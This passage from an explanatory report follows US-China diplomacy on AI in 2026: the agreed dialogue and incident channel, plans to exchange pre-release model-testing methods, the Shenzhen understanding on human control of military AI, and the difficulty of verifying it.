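They made more progress when Xi visited Washington that month. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits, with another round in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

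On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and Chinese governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The exchange could help each side understand what the other considers dangerous, which would be necessary for a treaty on AI limits, but it would not let either side check the other's models.

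Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) quotes Bessent as saying they had agreed that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how this will work. An inspector would find compliance very hard to confirm, because the same weapon could operate with or without a human decision.

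The Shenzhen understanding covers military uses of AI and does not limit AI capabilities. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that the leaders differ on wider rules. Bessent presented the understanding as separate from technological competition, so the United States does not appear to have offered chips in return. It had tightened restrictions on remote access to chips three days before the meeting.

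More chips might not have been a strong inducement. Bessent said Chinese companies had placed few orders for the H200, the best American chip they could buy with a licence, while China tried to develop its own. He thought China was probably many years behind, though he had an obvious reason to say so. If China caught up, O'Keefe's plan would be much weaker unless China joined it.

The talks resemble the nuclear cooperation agreement that Argentina and Brazil signed in 1980, which also did not provide for inspections. The two countries created their joint inspection agency, ABACC, 11 years later. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, with tariffs also on the agenda.
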